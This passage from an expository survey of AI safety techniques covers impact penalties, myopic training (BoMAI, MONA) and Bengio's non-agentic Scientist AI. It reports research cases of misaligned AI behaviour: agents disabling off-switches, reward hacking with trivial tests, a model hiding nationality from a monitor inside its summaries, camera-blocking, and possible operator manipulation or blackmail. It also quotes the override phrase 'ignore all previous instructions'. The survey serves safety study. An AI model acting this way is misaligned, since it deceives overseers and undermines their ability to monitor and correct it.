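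Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

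where

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| and Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

*R* is the reward for the task, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The penalty adds up how much the action raises or lowers these totals compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

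For example, a robot on a grid has a crate between it and its destination. It can push the crate into a corner, from which the robot can never retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route that moves the crate aside. The numbers below are illustrative, with each route treated as a single action and λ = 0.67.

| | Do nothing | Push into corner | Push aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: crate back where it started | 10 | 0 | 9 |
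| Attainable: crate beside the door | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Attainable: robot at its charger | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Penalty / scale (20) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The robot takes the longer route, although none of its goals is about corners. The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the designer cares about, because an action that ruins many goals probably ruins the designer's goal too. Turner and colleagues generated 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

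They tested the method in five gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. To pass, an agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, undoing its own good work, and interfering with a process already under way. The full method passed all five. An agent using relative reachability disabled its off-switch and undid its good work, and an agent with no penalty trapped the crate, bumped into the person and disabled its off-switch.

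### Compared with what, and when

Every side-effect penalty needs a baseline world against which to measure the agent's effects, and each of the obvious baselines gives the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Prevents changes that others make | Takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
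| The world if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own success to reduce the penalty | Rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break |
| The world if it had skipped only its latest action | Ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause | Spills coffee in a car that would crash anyway if it stopped steering |

The first two failures can make an agent behave worse with a penalty than without one. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and the never-acted baseline, where distant states counted for slightly less, scored 0. Comparing each action with skipping it corrected the behaviour in both the sushi and vase tests, and both research groups recommend it. The coffee example is Krakovna and colleagues' own objection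 to that choice. The designer could replace "do nothing" with "follow the road", but would then have to specify a safe default for every kind of task.

Comparing one step at a time also misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its one auxiliary goal is worth 1 for every step it stays on, with each later step counting γ = 0.996 times as much as the one before. If it disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference, 1, when it should be about 250.

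One solution is for the agent to compare two futures several steps ahead, one where it takes the action and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing all along. If the action prevents a shutdown, the agent is still on in the first future and off in the second, so the penalty is large. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later step instead of a single one, to catch effects that arrive later still. Both versions need a model that predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the researchers gave their agents a perfect one in both cases. The agent receives no penalty for a late effect that the model fails to predict.

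The off-switch example also shows why the penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to achieve its auxiliary goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes people want.

### Beyond gridworlds

Random goals are meaningful on a small grid. In the real world, they would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Designers could hide such details from the agent, but some details people can't see, such as the presence of poisonous gas, matter to them. Choosing which details matter therefore puts some human values into the measure. This is a limited problem, since the measure only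 has to be easier to write than a full account of what people value. Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent on a few relevant goals, such as handling vases and keeping a factory clean, and using those as the auxiliary set.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as hard to apply outside simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the full state of its environment. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) addresses this with a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the agent's beliefs about an environment it only partly observes. His design has five separate objectives: deference to people, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact, and the task reward. Low impact strictly outranks the task reward, so the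 system can't accept a larger side effect to earn more task reward. He proves an upper bound on the probability that the system violates any of the safety objectives, even when it has learned them imperfectly.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the method to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, including ratings by smaller models, and penalises an action by how far its scores differ from those of a safe default. It also adjusts λ automatically, changing it after each action by η × (ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a harmful action and falls by 0.01 after a harmless one, so it stays level on average when one action in ten is harmful.

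They tested this on text adventure games that people had annotated for ethical violations, with five smaller models rating the choices of a stronger one. In one game, the unrestricted model had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average score of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the score 49.0. Always taking the safest choice eliminated violations but scored 35.0. This shows that penalties can work outside gridworlds without ruining performance. But λ rises only after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't help with a failure that nobody survives. Overman and Bayati say that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to rare catastrophes.

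Other recent work measures or blocks side effects without building an aversion to them into the agent. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked last of four models on it, but first of the same four on another benchmark, TAC. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards outside the model, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. In its experiments, none of the trained models learned to ask the user when it was unclear which contact a request meant.

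### Large and useful acts

Turner and colleagues found that when λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, was above 1, their agent never finished its task by reaching the goal square. Reaching it ended the episode, which cut every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale it was divided by, so the agent's reward was 1 − λ, which is negative. Because a sufficiently cautious agent does nothing, they suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This reduces the danger of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

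On the grids, this works because the useful act is small and the harmful one is large. A first superhuman system might be valuable mainly for a very large act. Lowering λ enough to permit that act would also permit harmful acts of the same size, and the penalty alone doesn't separate the two. Having people carry out the act doesn't clearly help. If the system only designs a vaccine, the design still changes the world once people make it, and a forecast long enough to cover a slow disaster would also include the vaccine's benefits.

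Quantilizers have the same problem. With *q* = 1/1000, the system does about as well as the best of a thousand attempts by its trusted source. If people would come up with the plan the system needs only once in a trillion attempts, *q* has to be about a trillionth, and the guarantee allows up to a trillion times the ordinary risk. *When to use quantilization* therefore limits the method to tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, and leaves open whether any such task is important enough to change the overall situation.

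Proponents can reply that these methods don't have to make a system safe on their own. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* notes that people often criticise impact penalties for failing to do things their designers never meant them to do. One use it lists is adding a penalty to a roughly correct goal, so that a remaining mistake doesn't push the system to an extreme. This is less ambitious than making a badly aligned system safe, and it requires a good part of alignment to have succeeded already.

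## The case for short horizons

An impact penalty lowers a system's score for gaining power, whereas a short horizon removes most of the reason to gain it. Seizing resources or disabling an off-switch usually sets a system back at first and benefits it later. A myopic system optimizes only for results within a short horizon, such as one step or one episode of work, so it gives no weight to benefits that come after that.

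In a variant of Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, whether the system disables its off-switch depends on the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the system can spend its last step before shutdown either working, which earns 1, or disabling the switch, which earns nothing at that step but lets it earn 1 at every later step. Disabling the switch is then worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 only the current step counts, so the system keeps working until the operator switches it off.

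A short horizon only removes the incentive to pursue gains that arrive after it ends. A trading program that scores each order on that day's result has no reason to build up influence for next year, but it still has reason to manipulate the market if that is profitable by the close. The more a system can do in a day, the less a one-day horizon protects against, so a horizon that is safe for a weak system may be too long for a superhuman one.

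### One step or one episode

Most work on myopia concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. Training usually runs in episodes, each a series of steps with a definite end, such as a game of chess or a programming task.

A system that is myopic over an episode plans ahead to the end of the episode and gives no weight to anything afterwards. In chess, for example, it can sacrifice a piece on move ten to win on move forty. But it also has an incentive to control anything that affects its reward before the episode ends, including the person who gives the reward, so its designers have to isolate the episode from the rest of the world.

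A system that optimizes only for its current step has no reason to prepare for the next one. This prevents plots that take several steps, but it also prevents most useful work unless someone else plans ahead.

BoMAI, a theoretical design from 2020, optimizes only for reward within the current episode, and MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, optimizes only one step at a time. Both build the short horizon into the training objective, but that doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be short-sighted.

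### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives the system a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The next one starts only when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

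BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards, so nothing it causes outside can raise them. An ordinary reward maximiser that could take over the world would have a reason to do so, because it could then set its own reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would go on doing its tasks even if it knew everything and saw exactly how to take over.

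Inside the room, the system still has a reason to influence the operator. It earns its reward for a convincing answer, even a wrong one if the operator can't spot the error. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception an existential danger, so they expect people can fix it by trial and error. If a proposal is faulty, the operators can use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal, which makes them better judges of later proposals.

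They take blackmail more seriously. The system could threaten to cause damage outside unless it receives a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the damage off. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

Doing nothing is a good defence against a threat, but the point of building the system is to use its answers. If it designs a drug that convinces the operator but harms patients after the episode ends, it loses nothing. Sealing the room removes the system's reason to aim at harm outside, but the system still has no reason to take care. The safety of each answer therefore depends on how well people check it before they use it.

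### What the proofs assume

BoMAI keeps a large collection of world models and plans each episode with the most probable one. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it consults a human mentor less and less over time and eventually matches the mentor's performance. BoMAI hands the mentor whole episodes, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than the mentor in practice, because no person learns everything they could from the available observations.

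The proofs again assume that the truth is among the possibilities the system considers. To meet that assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it, so nobody can run it as designed.

The room alone is not enough for the safety result, because the system's behavior also depends on what it believes about the world. The operator types in a reward, which the computer stores in memory. One model of the world might predict the number typed, and another the number stored. The two models fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. A system that believed the second model could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later changed the stored number.

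Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving each model a starting weight, before any evidence arrives, proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to compute what happens during an episode. A model of the room alone can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens. A model in which outside events change the reward also has to compute those events, which should take more memory. If β = 1/2 and this takes 100 extra units, that model starts with about 10³⁰ times less weight. Evidence can't make up the difference if the two models predict the same observations.

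The main theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the system eventually settles for good on harmless models approaches 1. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that any sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind uses more memory than the true one. As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard for simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This modestly supports the idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it doesn't test the assumption itself.

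The bigger difficulty is that the theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually". It doesn't cover any particular early episode, whereas the argument for a bounded first system is that people may not survive an early mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the system will soon learn that it gets no reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that starts out ignorant, but much less so for a language model trained on text about the outside world before its first episode.

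### Approval instead of foresight

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a method for training the kind of system that companies already build. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose it to prevent reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want. They are most concerned with hacks that need at least two steps. These are harder to catch, partly because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

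Their example of a strategy that people couldn't evaluate is a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Go has a perfect scoring rule, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

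Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system in situation *sᵢ* to choose the action *aᵢ* that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[γ *r*(*sᵢ₊₁*, *aᵢ₊₁*) + γ² *r*(*sᵢ₊₂*, *aᵢ₊₂*) + …],

where *r* is the reward for a step, E is the expected value, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. MONA trains it to maximise

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *A*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*),

where *A* is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

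The first objective gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward from a trick that nobody foresaw. The second replaces this with the overseer's estimate of what will follow. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to recognise a trick to prevent it, because an action that only prepares for a trick will usually get no extra approval.

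Farquhar and colleagues prove the point about incentives with a causal diagram. Under ordinary training, an action can raise the system's total reward by influencing any later situation or reward, whereas under MONA it can do so only through the current situation, reward and approval. The system therefore still has a reason to manipulate the overseer's opinion of the current step, for example by making a bad action look promising.

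### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments they built to encourage hacking. In the main comparison, they gave both methods the same reward for each step, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem in plain language. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The environment represents cases where people rely on an AI system to help define success.

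The reward for the first step, writing tests, counted a tenth as much as the reward for the second, writing a program to pass them. Suppose the model can write either ten varied tests, six of which its program will pass, or one easy test ten times, which its program is sure to pass. Both sets earn 0.1 for the first step because all the tests are correct. Ordinary training adds the fraction of tests the program passes, for a total of 0.7 with the varied tests and 1.1 with the easy one. MONA credits the first step with only 0.1 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the easy test.

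After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote varied tests and a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the model's own tests, but MONA's programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

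Both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. MONA's reward didn't favour varied tests either, so the result probably depends partly on the model's existing habits. The researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at the problems for training to improve it.

**Deciding on loans.** The second environment is about reasoning that a model hides from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always indicated the rewarded decision, and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

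Under ordinary training, the model scored well above that limit, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised it. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced its performance. It had learned to carry this information through the summary in a form the monitor missed. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, it still hid the information. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, a model can hide its reasoning even when nobody has trained it to avoid a monitor.

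The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the system to push one box into the hole. The system earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. A system that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and earn nearly twice as much.

In the team's released data, ordinary training produced a system that blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. The approval here was ideal, because the researchers calculated it from the best strategy for the intended task. MONA also worked on a system that blocked the camera every time when training began, so it can remove bad behavior as well as avoid reinforcing it.

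In the grid, the researchers varied the horizon from a single step to the whole episode. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more likely, but when the approval was inaccurate, the system needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, an intermediate horizon gave good results without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside a grid, developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

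Another environment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, gave no clear result. The team expected ordinary training to teach the models to collude and keep prices low. The models tried colluding but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

### Why approval must not come from results

Improving approval by letting the task run on and observing the outcome brings the problem back. If *A* is the reward that the system itself goes on to collect, it equals the part of the ordinary objective that MONA removed, and MONA is then the same as ordinary training.

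Farquhar and colleagues tried a less extreme version in the loan environment. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The system in training could no longer cooperate with its later self, but it soon learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to use nationality, and the overseer saw only that the decisions scored well.

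The researchers rank ways of setting approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues | Misses good plans whose point the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may count on a trick without mentioning it |
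| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and counts the reward | The system can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Has the system finish in a simulator and judges the result | A trick that works in the simulator still pays |
| Has the system finish in reality and counts the reward | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. In the loan environment, a prediction market could fail because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed.

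Most real overseers would have to be models too, since people can't judge every step of a long training run. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (March 2026) replaced the ideal approval with approval from a program trained on examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of hacking, and the difference between the two was the reward. The best run had no hacking, but the system did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

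Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. The system usually failed to push the box into the hole, and a system that can't do the task can't cheat at it either. Heath's results therefore don't show whether the method prevented hacking or the approval was too weak to teach anything. The rates for ordinary training and ideal approval came from the original team's data, so Heath's comparison of the two doesn't independently confirm the result. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking that someone had already identified, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacking.

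### What it costs

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because ordinary training aims directly at that reward. In the coding environment this did no harm, since the extra reward came from tests that checked very little. In a task whose score measured exactly what we wanted, lower reward would mean worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have found AlphaGo's famous move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved of it.

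They still expect that MONA can exceed human performance. They prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn after it, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. The system can always take the expert's action, and it chooses a different one only when that scores higher. However, the overseer would have to know those values exactly, and the natural way to measure them, letting the expert finish the task and counting the reward, can bring reward hacking back.

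Overseers can also usually judge a plan more easily than they can invent it, and a system can explain its proposal before they decide. This widens the range of plans they can approve, but also makes it easier for the system to persuade them to approve a bad one. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In the coding environment, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints stored answers.

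Developers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough to evaluate and too small for the system to do unacceptable harm in any one of them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severe. A single answer from such a system could contain a complete design for a machine that no overseer understands. Breaking the design into parts helps only if people can judge each part without knowing what the whole will do.

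Removing the incentive to hack also doesn't guarantee that the system won't. A step that prepares for a hack may happen to look good to the overseer, and the system can then find the rest by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. They construct a small decision problem in which a system looking one step ahead gets a reward of 91 and one looking two steps ahead gets −91, so a slightly longer horizon doesn't always increase reward.

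For the systems of early 2025, they advised against using MONA in general and recommended better monitoring first. Developers could still detect most hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so MONA's loss of performance wasn't worth it. They made an exception for cases where developers can't accept even rare hidden failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to find them all. They compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

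Farquhar and colleagues expect the balance to change as systems become more capable, especially once models seem able to copy themselves to other computers. Developers should then assume that they will miss some important hacks, or find them too late to correct. At that point, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA may be necessary, though not sufficient.

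## The case for intelligence without goals

MONA limits how far ahead a system pursues its goal. Non-agentic systems are meant to have no goal at all, so that their answers don't depend on what will happen once somebody reads them.

The simplest version of this idea is Karnofsky's tool, which calculates the best action and displays it instead of carrying it out. No part of Google Maps, for example, scores whether the driver takes the route, so misleading the driver would not improve any score. Karnofsky's essay, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, distinguishes tools from the oracles that Yudkowsky's institute was discussing at the time, which were mostly confined agents. A tool might misunderstand a question, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

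He answered three objections in advance. The first was that a system needs data, and collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, and can recommend collecting more and explain why. The second was that very capable AI will come from programs that rewrite themselves and so become agents. He thought people could run such a process for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. The third was that people will build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the remedy was security, because programmers that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe goals.

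However, it can be hard to display a result in a way that users can check. Anyone can check a route on a map, but a program may choose one drug molecule out of billions through a calculation that nobody can follow. If the builders then make the program search for explanations that satisfy its users, it will be choosing words for their effect on people, which a tool was not supposed to do.

A commenter on the essay pointed to another problem by asking what a tool's forecasts assume. The tool might estimate what happens if people take an action, or what happens if it recommends that action. Only the second estimate accounts for the tool's own influence.

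Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has developed the idea furthest. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with philanthropic money in June 2025. LawZero is building the Scientist AI, which Bengio models on an idealised theoretical scientist who wants only to understand the data. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build superintelligent systems more safely.

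Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in the most detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would sort the training text into facts and claims, train a Predictor to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, and train an Explainer to suggest possible reasons. Ordinary code called the Scaffold would surround these two and decide what to release.

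### Facts and claims

A language model learns to predict what people would write. If the internet filled up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would tend to agree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain contextualization, in which the builders would sort the text and record most of it as facts about who said what. Even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time.

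| Source material | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| A verified measurement of the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 | The temperature, as a fact |
| A proven theorem | The theorem, as a fact |
| "Hello!" | That this person wrote "Hello!" |
| "Red is the best color" | That this person wrote it |
| A website's claim that the Earth is flat | That the site made the claim, with the date |

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, puts even the claims in scientific papers among the things people said. The system has to work out for itself whether they are true. Bayes' rule describes how:

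odds after seeing the text = odds before × P(text | claim true) / P(text | claim false).

If someone would write that the Earth is flat whatever its shape, their posts have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a million of them leave the odds unchanged. A measurement result that occurs 90% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false multiplies the odds of the claim by nine.

The sorting should also weaken a common attack on language models, in which a document contains an order such as "ignore all previous instructions". According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system would treat the order only as the fact that somebody wrote it.

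Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting statements into facts and claims must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. By default, they treat anything other than a measurement, a program's output or a proof as a claim. This limits the damage from false text, but it leaves few plain facts to learn from in fields other than science and mathematics.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

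The Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x*, and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Training pushes it towards a Bayesian posterior,

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*).

*Dₙ* is the sorted dataset. *P*₀ is the prior. It assigns a probability to every possible account of how the world works before any data arrive, with higher probabilities for shorter accounts. The training loss *J*(*Q*) is zero only if *Q* matches *Pₙ* on every question.

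Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because only the prior and the data determine it. It can still be wrong, for instance if there is little data. When two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages their predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the system has no drive to run an experiment that would show which theory is right.

Nobody can compute *Pₙ* exactly, but more computing power should bring *Q* closer to it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues therefore expected that more computing power would make the Scientist AI safer as well as more accurate, but would make agents more dangerous.

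The Explainer suggests statements that might account for a piece of data. When the data record someone's claim, the suggestions must include the claim itself. For example, if a company writes that its drug is harmless, the Explainer must suggest that the drug is harmless, and might also suggest that the company wants to sell it. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each statement. This trains the Predictor to judge facts in fields where its data contain only what people said.

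The Explainer can also help with hard questions, for example by sketching a proof whose steps the Predictor then rates. For any statement *z*,

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*z* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + *P*(not *z* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, not *z*).

Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of blocking a certain enzyme, and a patient has a 90% chance of recovering if the enzyme is blocked and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of recovery is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the Predictor's probabilities are exact, replacing the enzyme claim with any other claim *z* gives the same answer, so a useless suggestion from the Explainer only wastes effort. This helps explain why Fornasiere and colleagues can tolerate an Explainer that sometimes offers misleading arguments. The protection is weaker when the probabilities are only approximate, because the choice of *z* affects which errors enter the answer.

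### Withholding an answer

LawZero illustrates the outer code with a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. The estimate is 30%, which is far too high, so the user gets no prediction.

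In the formal version, the guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. If *H* is the harmful event and *q* the answer, it calculates

logit *Q*(*H* | release *q*) − logit *Q*(*H* | release nothing),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α. LawZero doesn't give a risk for saying nothing. If it were 1%, the difference would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and with α = 0.5 the Scaffold would withhold the answer. If the risk were already 29%, the difference would be only 0.05 and the Scaffold would release it. The guardrail responds only to the difference an answer makes, and it assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

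A series of questions is harder to handle than a single one. Our toxin-maker could ask about fifty variations of the recipe. If the Scaffold gave low probabilities for those that fail and withheld answers for those that work, the toxin-maker could tell which recipes work. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many answers, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large risk. Their safety argument has to assume that an ideal guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable.

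Someone also has to define *H*. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition in which a powerful system could find no loopholes would arguably solve alignment by itself. They can accept an imperfect definition because they use it only in the guardrail and the analysis, and never train the Predictor to achieve or avoid *H*.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A goal could still enter through the Predictor's effect on the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result accurately. One sure way is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

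A forecaster that can't act directly can still affect events if people act on its forecasts. For example, a bank might have a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is 20%, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because depositors panic. Either forecast would be accurate if published. But the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 for the 99% forecast. A system rewarded for low squared error would therefore do better by publishing the 99% forecast and causing the panic. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that an oracle can make questions easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world.

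Bengio and colleagues respond with a training rule they call consequence-invariance. The loss, the updates to the network and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the real or predicted consequences of releasing the Predictor's answers. They train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past records, so it can't improve its score by influencing later events. The rule forbids reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and picking the version that proves most accurate after release. Later events may enter the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records.

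The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, or the guardrail wouldn't work. During training, therefore, the builders ask it questions of the form "if you published *q*, how likely would *y* be?" for many values of *q*. A forecast is consistent if

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, publish *q*).

The bank has two consistent forecasts, 20% and 99%. The Scaffold chooses between them by a rule that people can read and audit, such as taking the one with the lower risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast is consistent, as when drivers avoid any road where they expect a jam. The Scaffold then takes the one that comes closest. In an earlier version, the Predictor made forecasts as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

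Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider relabellings σ of future events that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every such σ.

In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Because left and right are mirror images, a Predictor that pushes the point right from +2 must push it left from −2. It therefore can't steer the point to +5, which would take a push to the right from both places. It can steer the point to 0, because that takes opposite pushes from the two places. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They require the training process to treat mirror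 images alike, but a trained Predictor may still favour one side through random error.

### The safety theorem

Consequence-invariance means training doesn't reward a Predictor for steering the world. Training might still accidentally produce one that does, and the main theorem in "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor" is about how likely that is.

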